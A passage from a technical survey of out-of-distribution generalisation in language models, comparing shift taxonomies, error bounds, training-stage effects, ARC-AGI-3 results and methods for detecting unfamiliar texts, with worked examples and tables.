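An earlier comparison had found that most methods designed for OOD generalisation did no better than ordinary training. Ye and colleagues suspected that this was because each method helps with at most one kind of shift. They tested 15 methods on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy was above the error bar of ordinary training and lost a point for each where it was below.

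| Method | Diversity shift: average accuracy | Points | Correlation shift: average accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.5% | 0 | 63.1% | 0 |
| RSC | 71.1% | +2 | 61.4% | −1 |
| MMD | 69.7% | +2 | 68.5% | −1 |
| SagNet | 70.4% | +1 | 62.0% | −2 |
| VREx | 70.0% | −1 | 71.7% | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 68.9% | −1 | 63.7% | +1 |
| IRM | 70.3% | −1 | 73.0% | 0 |

The table shows the five methods with a positive total on either side, along with IRM, which had the highest average under correlation shift. Each of the five has a negative total on the other side.

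The point system exaggerates some tiny differences. On PACS, the error bar of ordinary training rounds to zero, so MMD earned a point for scoring 81.7% against 81.5%. Its average under diversity shift is lower than that of ordinary training, despite its two points. VREx and GroupDRO have positive totals only because of Colored MNIST, where VREx scored 56.3% and ordinary training scored 29.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On CelebA and NICO, which consist of real photographs, no method beat ordinary training by more than 2.2 percentage points. So the results are better evidence that these methods failed to overcome realistic shortcuts than that each kind of shift needs its own method.

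A small extra experiment supports the second idea. ImageNet-V2 is a new collection of photographs that people can hardly tell apart from ImageNet, but its estimated correlation shift is 0.49. Ye and colleagues tried three methods that had scored zero or more points under diversity shift. All three did worse than ordinary training, which got 32.4%. RSC, which had scored two points under diversity shift, came last with 28.3%.

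Ye and colleagues left open whether any single method could handle both shifts. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) reports good results on both with a method that adapts a large pretrained vision-language model. It reports an improvement of more than 20% on NICO over the methods in *OoD-Bench*, but much of this may come from the pretraining, because Ye and colleagues had trained their NICO networks without pretraining. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the division to study a family of interpretable models.

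### Cases that changed sides

Several cases have no settled place in the taxonomy of Yang and colleagues. The table shows where three of them appear in the survey's main text and in its tables of earlier research.

| Case | Preprint: text | Preprint: tables | Published version: text | Published version: tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional generalisation | Features | Features | Data | Features |
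| Contrast sets | Features | Features | Data | Features |
| HANS and its heuristics | Features | Data | Features | Data |

Yang and colleagues moved the paragraph on compositional generalisation from one half to the other almost unchanged, but left the tables as they were. The classification of HANS is even less settled. The preprint's section on data also cites the HANS paper, by McCoy and colleagues, as an example of datasets with different label sets. Both versions put the heading "annotation artifacts" in the table of data problems, although the text uses the best-known artefact, hypothesis length, as its main example of a feature problem.

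Some of this is careless editing, but compositional generalisation is hard to place for a deeper reason. A tiny dataset of phrases about food makes the difficulty exact. Each phrase makes up a quarter of its distribution:

| Training phrase | Label | Test phrase | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | positive | not good | negative |
| bad | negative | not bad | positive |
| fresh | positive | fresh | positive |
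| not fresh | negative | not fresh | negative |

Every word in the test set also occurs in the training set, but "not good" and "not bad" are new combinations. If z is the whole phrase, four phrases occur in only one of the two sets, and the diversity shift is ½ × 4 × ¼ = 0.5. The phrases in both sets keep their labels, so the correlation shift is 0. If z is only the adjective, the test set has no new values, and the diversity shift is 0. But "good" and "bad" have exchanged labels, so the correlation shift is ½ × (¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2) = 0.5.

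The same two datasets therefore show pure diversity shift or pure correlation shift, depending on the unit of description. As with the new sentiment words, this result comes from applying the formulas to causal features. The two descriptions also correspond to different mistakes. A model that treats each phrase as an indivisible unit would have to guess the labels of "not good" and "not bad", while one that looks only at the adjective would get both wrong. Yang and colleagues could thus defend either placement, but choosing one means making a claim about how models read phrases.

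Contrast sets raise a different difficulty. Experts make them by slightly editing existing test examples, usually so that the correct label changes. In a film review, an expert might replace "delightful" with "tedious" and leave the rest unchanged, including the studio's name. Model B from the studio example, which uses only the name, would give both versions the same label, so it would get one of each pair right and score 50% on any contrast set made this way.

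Making these edits doesn't require a model, and the result is an ordinary collection of labelled texts, which is a reason to count contrast sets as data, as the published text does. But their purpose is to reveal which features a model relies on, and the experts who write them often have particular shortcuts in mind. The same is true of HANS. In each case, the test set is data, but it exposes a failure in the model's features, so a survey can consistently file the research under either heading.

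### Whole texts and single features

As the mascara and studio examples showed, the distinction between covariate and concept shift also depends on what counts as the input. A formula connects the two descriptions. Let z be a feature of the text x, such as the studio's name. The probability of a label given the feature is an average over the texts that have it:

p(y|z) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|z)

A change in p(x|z) can change p(y|z) even if p(y|x) stays fixed for every text. For example, when a studio starts to make bad films, more of the reviews that name it are complaints, although the correct label for each review stays the same. Correlation shift in general works this way in the framework of Ye and colleagues, because they assume one fixed rule for labelling whole inputs and measure changes in p(y|z).

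The word "good" in the phrases about food is a similar case, because its label changes only if one ignores the "not". The difference between covariate and concept shift is definite once the input is fixed, so neither example shows that it is arbitrary. But for a model that uses only part of the input, the problem is in effect different from the one its developers specified.

### Can a distance between datasets predict failure?

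One objection to calling the data distribution "model-independent" is that no model-independent distance between datasets could predict which models will fail. The studio example proves this for any distance expressed as a single number, since models A and B face the same two distributions and only B fails. Total variation does not contradict this, because it only sets an upper limit that holds for every possible classifier and does not predict the loss of any particular one.

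Ben-David and colleagues made the ceiling more useful by letting the distance depend on a class of classifiers, H. For two classifiers h and h′, let dis_P(h, h′) be the share of inputs from the training distribution P on which they disagree, and dis_Q(h, h′) the share for the test distribution Q. The distance is the largest possible change in disagreement:

D_H = max |dis_P(h, h′) − dis_Q(h, h′)|

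where the maximum runs over all pairs in H. (Ben-David and colleagues define the distance as twice this number, then halve it in the bound.)

Now let h\* be the classifier in H with the lowest combined error on the two distributions, and let λ be that combined error. A classifier's error on the test can't exceed the error of h\* plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree, so

error_Q(h) ≤ error_Q(h\*) + dis_Q(h, h\*).

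Moving the disagreement from Q to P costs at most D_H:

error_Q(h) ≤ error_Q(h\*) + dis_P(h, h\*) + D_H.

On P, two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their errors. Substituting this gives the bound:

error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + D_H + λ.

The published version has one more term, for the uncertainty of estimating D_H from samples.

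In the studio example, A and B disagree on 14% of training reviews and 82% of test reviews. If H contains both models and their opposites (which always give the other label), D_H is 0.68. The best joint classifier is A, with an error of 10% on each distribution, so λ is 0.20. The bound for B is then 0.05 + 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.93, close to its true error of 0.90. Smaller classes give different distances for the same data:

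| Classifiers in H | D_H | λ | Bound on test error | True test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and their opposites | 0.68 | 0.20 | A: 0.98; B: 0.93 | A: 0.10; B: 0.90 |
| A and its opposite | 0 | 0.20 | A: 0.30 | A: 0.10 |
| B and its opposite | 0 | 0.95 | B: 1.00 | B: 0.90 |

For classifiers that use only the sentiment word, the distance between the training and test distributions is 0, and the bound correctly limits how much accuracy A can lose. For classifiers that use only the studio's name, the distance is also 0, because D_H compares texts without their labels and each name is as common in the test as in training, but B's accuracy collapses. The bound still holds because λ is large, but calculating λ requires labelled examples from the test distribution, which could be used to measure B's accuracy directly.

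The objection is therefore right about prediction, but it does not refute the taxonomy. As the studio example showed, a shift can be described without reference to any model, even if the harm it does depends on the model.

This reply works best when someone has already chosen which features to describe. Two large collections of text differ in many ways, and researchers look for the differences they expect to affect a model. Sometimes the choice of features itself depends on a model. The estimates in *OoD-Bench* are based on features that a network extracts, and they changed when the network did. Seegmiller and Preum measured shifts in user prompts with language models' own representations, because those from a separate system might not match the model's, and averaged the results over three models. This probably makes the measure more relevant to those models, but it no longer describes the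 data alone.

### A division into three

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers much of the same research but divides it into three fields. Domain generalisation deals with natural changes of genre or population. Research on dataset biases deals with accidental clues such as word overlap. Adversarial robustness deals with inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail. The fields differ in what researchers need to know to create a test and in how they score the results.

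| Field | Knowledge needed to create the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | The domain | The usual metric, such as accuracy |
| Dataset biases | The bias, or nothing in particular | The usual metric |
| Adversarial robustness | The model | Share of attacks that succeed, and number of attempts |

In this scheme, a test for dataset biases, such as HANS, is like domain generalisation in that both use fixed collections of texts on which anyone can test any model. Only an adversarial attack is aimed at a particular model. Some attacks use the model's internal parameters to calculate which replacement word would do the most damage. Others use only the probabilities the model gives to each label, or its final answers. Li and colleagues therefore treat only adversarial attacks as model-dependent, while Yang and colleagues put shortcuts on the model's side.

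The surveys differ because Li and colleagues mainly classify tests, while Yang and colleagues try to classify the sources of failure. The same text can have different sources. For example, "plcae" is noise if a hurried writer mistypes "place", but it is an adversarial example if an attacker tries many misspellings and keeps that one because it changes a model's answer.

Even the dependence on a model can weaken. Researchers sometimes create adversarial examples with one model and then test others on them, so the examples become an ordinary dataset. ANLI, a textual inference dataset, began similarly. Crowd workers saw a model's predictions as they tried to write examples that would fool it. Yang and colleagues list ANLI among the data problems. Anyone can now describe its texts without reference to a model, but a model's mistakes helped determine which texts it contains.

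Li and colleagues treat all three fields as the study of covariate shift, but warn that some tests may not satisfy that assumption. An automated attack can alter a text so much that people would label it differently. A dataset designed to remove a bias can also change how common each label is. For example, PAWS, a test of paraphrase recognition, balances the labels among sentence pairs that share many words, so that word overlap no longer predicts the answer.

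The three fields also interact. Li and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed examples with obvious shortcuts from the training data. This sometimes improved results on tests for dataset biases, but it could lower accuracy in new domains and make models easier to attack, perhaps because the deleted examples also contained useful information about language.

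## Models with several training stages and undisclosed data

The formulas in the previous sections compare one training distribution with one test distribution, but a current language model has no single P_train. Its developers pretrain it on a large body of text, tune it on examples of instructions with good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own data, and developers rarely publish all of it. Researchers who call a test "out of distribution" for such a model have to choose a stage to compare it with, often without access to that stage's data.

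### Five axes and the assumed shift

Hupkes and colleagues made the training stage part of their taxonomy. They classify experiments rather than failures and describe each one on five axes.

| Axis | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the researchers test generalisation | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness |
| Generalisation type | What the model has to cope with | New combinations, grammatical structures, tasks, languages or domains; accidental correlations |
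| Shift type | How the distributions differ | Covariate, concept, full, multiple, assumed |
| Shift source | Where the data come from | Separate natural collections; one natural collection split artificially; natural and generated data; generated data only |
| Shift locus | Which stages the shift lies between | Five options, listed below |

Research with a cognitive motivation examines whether models generalise as people do, and research with an intrinsic motivation examines whether a model has learned the intended task. HANS, which Yang and colleagues classified under data in one place and under features in another, fits easily into this scheme. It uses generated data to test for accidental correlations under a covariate shift.

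The locus depends on how many steps lie between the untrained network and the test:

θ₀ → θ̂ → θ\*

Pretraining turns the initial parameters θ₀ into θ̂, further training turns θ̂ into θ\*, and researchers test θ\*.

| Locus | Where the data differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Train–test | Between the only training set and the test | A network trained from scratch on short commands and tested on long ones |
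| Fine-tune train–test | Between the fine-tuning data and the test | A pretrained model fine-tuned on film reviews and tested on book reviews |
| Pretrain–train | Between pretraining and fine-tuning; the test matches the fine-tuning data | A general model adapted to medical notes and tested on more of them |
| Pretrain–test | Between pretraining and the test, usually with no training in between | A pretrained model that receives a new task in its prompt |
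| Multiple | At both steps | A general model fine-tuned on English reviews and tested on German ones |

The locus determines which training stage a result is about. For example, the study of WildChat prompts compared two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so its results concern only the fine-tuning data.

Hupkes and colleagues use "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalisation without showing, by measurement or from earlier research, that the training and test data differ. The term describes what the researchers checked, whereas four of the other shift types describe how the distributions differ. Some researchers rely on general knowledge of language. Others have no access to the training data, as with many models tested on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. Hupkes and colleagues also include the papers that introduced GPT-3 and PaLM, whose researchers had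 the data but published no extensive analysis of how it related to the tests.

The preprint classifies 619 experiments from 449 papers. The published version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments. The preprint's papers all come from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, and use some form of "generalise" in the title or abstract. Its counts therefore miss related work that uses other terms. More than 30% of the experiments tested new domains, and only 3% were motivated by fairness. The vast majority studied covariate shift, and in most, the shift was between the training or fine-tuning data and the test data.

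Hupkes and colleagues found more assumed shifts than they had expected, mostly in pretrain–test experiments, and the share grew over the five years for which they tracked trends. They call this "a movement of the field in the wrong direction" and suspect that the main cause is the use of huge training collections, many of which are not public. By their criteria, most tests of today's commercial models would involve an assumed shift.

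### Out of distribution for which stage?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, extend the definition to any number of stages. Each stage k has its own distribution, and an input x is out of distribution with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under that distribution, for instance if

p_k(x) < τ_k

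where τ_k is a chosen threshold. The input is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for some stage that matters to the task.

Their example is a coding request in an unusual format, which may be familiar from pretraining but not from instruction tuning. Suppose a programmer pastes in a half-finished file and writes the request as a comment in the middle. Such files are common in public code, but instruction-tuning examples usually state the task in a plain sentence. If the format makes up one in 1,000 pretraining documents and one in a million tuning examples, it is in-distribution for pretraining and OOD for tuning at a threshold of one in 100,000.

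The model might then add more comments to the file instead of writing the code. Wang and colleagues would call this a failure to follow instructions, not a lack of knowledge. One can test this by making the same request in a plain sentence, since correct code would show that the model already had the knowledge.

| Request | Pretraining | Instruction tuning | Likely failure | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
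| Well-known library, odd format | Familiar | Unfamiliar format | Ignores the request | Rephrase it, or add such formats to the tuning data |
| Library released last week, usual format | Unfamiliar subject | Familiar format | Invents functions | Supply the documentation |

More pretraining on code would do little for the first request, and more practice with instructions would do little for the second. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a question about yesterday's news, which needs a search, and a twenty-digit multiplication, which needs a calculator. They argue that adjusting a model's parameters cannot add a fact that is missing from both the model and the new inputs. This is convincing for yesterday's news but less so for multiplication, because a model that reasons in writing can work through the steps.

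This definition has the same difficulty as the earlier ones in relating whole texts to single features. The figures above are for a format, while p_k(x) is the probability of an exact text, which is tiny for almost any long request. A question about a library released last week is also improbable under the tuning distribution as a whole, even if its format is common. We can call the question familiar from tuning only if we decide that format is the feature that matters.

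The definition also considers only inputs, although the outputs for the same input can differ between stages. An exam question in a pretraining document may be followed by another exam question, while in instruction tuning the correct continuation is an answer. The input is the same but p(y|x) changes, so this is a concept shift between two training stages. Hupkes and colleagues note that concept and full shifts typically occur between pretraining and fine-tuning.

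### Substitutes for the missing data

Wang and colleagues call a training stage's distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative sample, and unobservable if there is no sample. For many commercial models, the pretraining distribution is partially observable or unobservable. Researchers have several workarounds, but none fully replaces the data.

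One way to test a model whose training data is undisclosed is to write a program that generates questions. These questions almost certainly appear in no training set, and the programmer controls exactly what varies between them. But they may still be of a familiar kind, since the model may have trained on thousands of similar ones. It is also unclear how far results on generated data apply to ordinary text. Only 11% of the experiments in the preprint by Hupkes and colleagues used generated data alone, and they found very few studies that compared such results with results on natural data.

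Another approach is to test a model on data newer than its training data. Early testers of ChatGPT used datasets that appeared after its training data ended in 2021. More recently, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. A later release date rules out copies of the test in the training data, but it does not establish a large distribution shift. Product reviews from 2022 resemble those from 2020, and a sequel to a popular game probably has much in common with the original.

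#### Typing errors in TinyStories

Researchers can also train a small model from scratch, so they know its whole training distribution. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typing errors, so misspelt words should be new to the model. The model read one character at a time, so a misspelling could not also change how the text was split into tokens.

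They looked for signs of the shift inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks down the first one's internal activity, a list of numbers a, into a few components from a large stock:

z = ReLU(Wa + b), a ≈ Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each component is either active or absent. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

‖a − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many components. Here a had 512 numbers and z had 4,096. (Suresh and colleagues call the components "features" or "concepts", but they are patterns of activity in the model, not properties of the input.)

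The number of active components rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. When every word contained an error, the number was nearly 30% higher than for clean text. Suresh and colleagues then combined the number and rarity of the active components with the reconstruction error in a single score, and used it to select examples for further training on misspelt text. Training on examples above the 70th percentile gave a final loss more than 3% lower than training on those in the bottom tenth, which suggests that the score identifies text the model can still learn from.

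They also added typing errors to the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Share of words with an error | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5-thinking-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 82.1% | 91.3% |
| 5% | 51.0% | 74.9% | 86.5% |

The distribution shift is only assumed for these models, since their training data is undisclosed. Their pretraining data almost certainly contained many misspelt words, though perhaps few misspelt exam questions. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5% of words had an error and only 6 more when the share rose to 75%, so something besides the number of errors probably affects the score.

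The internal measure is also harder to interpret in a large model. Llama's number of active components also rose with the misspellings, but its autoencoder was trained on chat conversations, not on Llama's pretraining data. A high count therefore indicates text that is unusual compared with those conversations. For the small model, the misspellings can be checked against the training corpus to confirm that they are new, but a model with 25 million parameters is a poor guide to how well a large model handles them.

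### Shifts that the text does not show

Even full access to the training data would not reveal every shift. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) separates the part of a shift that a model can register from the part it cannot. A variable can be missing because the text doesn't contain it, as with the identity of a speaker who uses a reclaimed slur, or because it is lost when the model converts the text into numbers.

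Suppose researchers have labelled examples from the training distribution P but only unlabelled texts from the test distribution Q. They can estimate the test error with the reweighting described earlier, where α is the weight of each training example. A more reliable version also uses a prediction g of the loss on each text:

estimate = E_P[α(ℓ − g)] + E_Q[g]

where E_P and E_Q are averages over the two distributions. The estimate is correct if either α or g is correct. In practice, both have to be calculated from h(x), the model's numerical representation of the text. If the distributions also differ in something that h(x) leaves out, the estimate can be wrong by up to

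ρ C_Y C_D σ ν

The five factors are as follows:

- σ² is the average squared error of g as a prediction of the loss;
- ν² is the average squared weight, which is 1 if P and Q look identical in h(x);
- C_Y² is the share of σ² that the omitted variables would explain;
- C_D² is the proportion by which the omitted variables would increase ν²;
- ρ is the correlation between the resulting changes in g and in α.

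The film and book classifier gets 5% of film reviews and 25% of book reviews wrong, and the share of book reviews rises from 10% in training to 90% at test. If h(x) contains no information about the genre, the two distributions look identical and every weight is 1. The estimated test error is then the training error of 7%, while the true test error is 23%.

With a constant prediction of 0.07, σ² is 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.0651. Knowing the genre would explain 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036 of this, so C_Y² is 0.0036 / 0.0651, or 0.055. The correct weights are 1/9 for films and 9 for books, with an average square of 8.11 instead of 1, so C_D² is 7.11. Books have both the higher error and the higher weight, which makes ρ equal to 1. The product is

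√(0.055 × 7.11 × 0.0651 × 1) = 0.16

which is exactly the 16 points that the estimate missed.

Researchers can calculate σ and ν from the data they have, but the other three factors depend on variables they lack. Lin and colleagues suggest finding plausible values for these factors by hiding some known information and measuring the effect. Researchers with labelled test examples can instead work backwards from the true error, but then they no longer need the bound to predict it. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues had the same limitation.

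Lin and colleagues applied their method to GPT-4.1's answers to competition problems from MATH, which they expected to be in its training data, and to altered versions from MATH-Perturb. Some alterations changed only surface details such as the numbers, while others changed the logic needed to solve the problems. The standard correction was too optimistic about both kinds, especially the problems with new logic. When the researchers based the correction on BERT or similar older models, ν² was close to 1, which meant there was hardly any difference for these models between the original problems and those with new logic. The difference was much larger for GPT-4.1.

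The method assumes that anything possible in the test was also possible in training, including the values of the omitted variables. Memorisation may break this assumption. If GPT-4.1's training data had included every original problem and none of the altered ones, then whether a problem appeared in that data would be an omitted variable whose values do not overlap between the two sets. The correct weights would be infinite and the bound would be uninformative.

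Lin and colleagues also trained simple models to minimise the worst-case error that the bound allows. On Amazon reviews with artificial labels, where they knew which variables they had hidden, the method's advantage over the standard correction grew as those variables became more important. On two datasets with real labels, the method improved results at first as they raised the assumed value of ρC_YC_D, then worsened them. The best value was about 0.8 for EmoBank, a set of sentences rated for how positive they seem, and about 0.06 for comments labelled as hate speech or not. They had split EmoBank by the emotion the writer intended, which readers can only infer, so a large hidden shift is plausible there.

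### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 puzzle games designed to be unlike anything a model has practised. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are deliberately out of distribution relative to those 25, and half of the 110 are "semi-private", meaning that the foundation shows them to commercial models through the developers' servers.

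A level's score is the human number of actions divided by the model's, then squared, up to a limit. A model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level, so a model with a very low overall score can still have solved some levels.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
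| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest score at the launch in March. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026) also reports the 100% figure in *ARC Prize 2026*.

#### The effect of the setup

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The games and the model's training are the same in both setups, so the games' distance from the training data cannot explain the 37-point gap between them in September.

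The setup may itself be out of distribution for one training stage. According to OpenAI, its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and the official setup deleted that reasoning after every move. On the public games, keeping it and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. As with the coding request, an unfamiliar format seems to have hidden some of the model's ability. But a person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, so unfamiliarity does not explain the whole gap. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with private reasoning switched off and 17.5% with a little of it, perhaps because switching it off left no private reasoning to delete.

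Other changes around a model can help greatly on one game and not at all on another. The foundation describes a program, built with knowledge of three public games, that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports 99% on the public games with unchanged models and a program that makes them write out each game's rules as code. Some levels do not require a trained model. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a systematic search that solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in six preview games without any learning.

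#### Wider generalisation or wider training?

Scores may have risen from March to November because the models became better at handling unfamiliar games, or because their training now covers games of this kind. We cannot tell which from the scores. Suppose one developer uses no puzzle games in training, while another generates a million with grids, controls and rules similar to those of the private games. Both models could score 100% on the private games, which neither had seen before. The first model would have generalised far beyond its training data, while the second would have handled new mixtures of familiar parts.

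The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, which use static grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat. As evidence, the foundation cites a passage in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the colour code of the ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The passage is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising since many puzzles are public. It is much weaker evidence that practice on similar puzzles explains the model's scores.

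In January, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argued that the reasoning of current models depends on how well their training covers a subject. Either training has since come to cover these games, or the later scores are strong evidence against that argument. ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra does not include the information about training data needed to decide between the two.

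Some evidence suggests wider generalisation. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and it invented a compact notation for the rules and state of each game. ARC Prize calls the results meaningful progress towards generalisation. However, a model trained on a million similar games might also play efficiently, and might have already learned such a notation in training.

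Open competition entries reduce the uncertainty about training data but do not remove it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model. The system trained no weights on the test games and learned about each game only through its context and its own files. However, the model's public weights do not reveal what data the original developer used for pretraining.

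### Data and features without a known P_train

Undisclosed training data makes data-distribution problems harder to identify than feature-distribution problems. Researchers can still compare two collections of text, but a data-distribution problem is a difference from the *training* data, so without those data it remains a hypothesis. A claim that the data differ must also specify the training stage. For example, technology and biology texts differ in vocabulary, but a model pretrained on much of the web was probably trained on both. If a classifier built on that model is fine-tuned on one domain and tested on the other, the test data differ from its fine-tuning data but may differ negligibly from its pretraining data.

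Studying the feature-distribution problem depends less on disclosed training data, because researchers can edit inputs and see whether a model's answers change. This can show that the model relies on a feature, but not that it learned the feature as a shortcut from a correlation in training. Shaib and colleagues faced this limitation with GPT-4o.

Fixing a model's reliance on a shortcut also requires knowing which training stage produced it. BERT's reliance on word overlap came from fine-tuning, while reward-seeking comes from reinforcement learning. If a model ignores a request because of how the request is formatted, the fix probably belongs in instruction tuning.

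## What the taxonomy is for

Yang and colleagues want their taxonomy to show the limits of current methods, stress the importance of OOD robustness and give readers quick access to the literature. Knowing whether a failure comes from the data or from a model's features might also help a developer to detect unfamiliar inputs, choose a remedy, interpret a test score or explain a fall in performance. Researchers have studied all four problems, but they have usually used their own categories.

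### Choosing a detector

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found that the best way to flag OOD texts depends on the kind of shift. They divide the features of a text x into background features φ_b, such as a review's genre, and semantic features φ_s, such as words of praise. Background features are equally common under every label y, and semantic features are not:

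p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b), p(φ_s | y) ≠ p(φ_s)

They also assume that the two sets are independent, so p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b). A background shift mainly changes φ_b, as when book reviews replace film reviews. A semantic shift mainly changes φ_s, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for a meal voucher. Yang and colleagues would class both as data problems, since the first involves a new domain and the second an unseen label.

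Arora and colleagues compared two detectors. One is the confidence rule discussed earlier, with max p(y|x) as the score. The other uses a language model fine-tuned on the training texts, which gives each text the score

s(x) = exp((1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

where T is the number of tokens. This is the reciprocal of perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Each detector flags a text if its score falls below a threshold.

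Bayes' rule explains why confidence misses background shifts:

p(y|x) ∝ p(φ_b|y) p(φ_s|y) p(y) ∝ p(φ_s|y) p(y)

The background factor is the same for every label, so it cancels out of the label probabilities. An ideal classifier is therefore as confident about a delightful novel as about a delightful film. Perplexity depends on the whole text, so it rises when the background changes. But backgrounds vary so much between texts that they can hide a change in the few words that determine the label. In a simulation with 40 semantic and 160 background features, confidence generally detected semantic shifts better than the exact probability p(x) did, but it could not detect background shifts.

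The main experiment used a RoBERTa classifier and a small GPT-2, each with a little over 100 million parameters. The detection scores below are the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random OOD text as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the change in the classifier's accuracy on the OOD texts, in percentage points.

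| Training data | OOD data | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes | News, 36 other classes | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 other classes | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |
| SST-2 | IMDB | Background | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | Background | 96.9 | 82.6 | −6.3 |
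| IMDB | Yelp | Background | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | Background | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | Background | 86.6 | 61.8 | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | Background | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | Background | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | Background | 81.4 | 55.5 | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | Background | 75.7 | 56.1 | −4.4 |
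| MNLI | RTE | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

The expected detector won on 13 of the 14 pairs. The exception is MNLI with RTE, another textual inference dataset. MNLI covers several genres, which may make RTE's texts less surprising to a model trained on it. The evidence on semantic shifts is thin because it comes from only two pairs, both about sorting texts by topic.

A detectable shift doesn't always harm accuracy. Perplexity separates Yelp reviews from SST-2 almost perfectly, yet the SST-2 classifier gets 94.4% of the Yelp reviews right, slightly more than on its own test set. A developer who rejected every unusual text would discard mostly correct answers. Confidence separates this pair badly, partly because the classifier's high confidence on Yelp reviews is justified. Arora and colleagues suggest that when the background changes, adapting a model to the new domain may be more useful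 than detection.

The rule fails on datasets that researchers built to expose weaknesses. The first row below uses IMDB reviews that people edited slightly to reverse the verdict. The other rows use inference examples to test models trained on MNLI.

| Challenge set | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IMDB reviews | Semantic | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| Antonyms | Semantic | 4.5 | 55.3 |
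| Numerical reasoning | Semantic | 27.5 | 75.8 |
| HANS | Background | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| Added negation | Background | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| Added length | Background | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| Spelling errors | Background | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| Added word overlap | Background | 42.4 | 61.7 |

Perplexity performs best on only one of the five background shifts. Its scores far below 50 come from repetition, which language models predict easily. For example, one set lengthens each premise by repeating "and true is true" five times, and GPT-2 assigns the result lower perplexity than real MNLI text.

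Confidence is a poor way to detect the shift on most of these sets because a classifier that relies on a shortcut remains confident when the shortcut fails. In the studio example, Model B uses only the studio's name and is 95% confident about every review, in training and test alike. Its confidence therefore cannot distinguish test reviews from training reviews (a score of 50), even though its accuracy falls to 10%. A detector based on how often each word and name occur together in training would score 84, because 82% of test reviews contain a combination found in only 14% of training reviews. Developers who suspect a feature-distribution problem should therefore not rely on the model's own confidence to find it.

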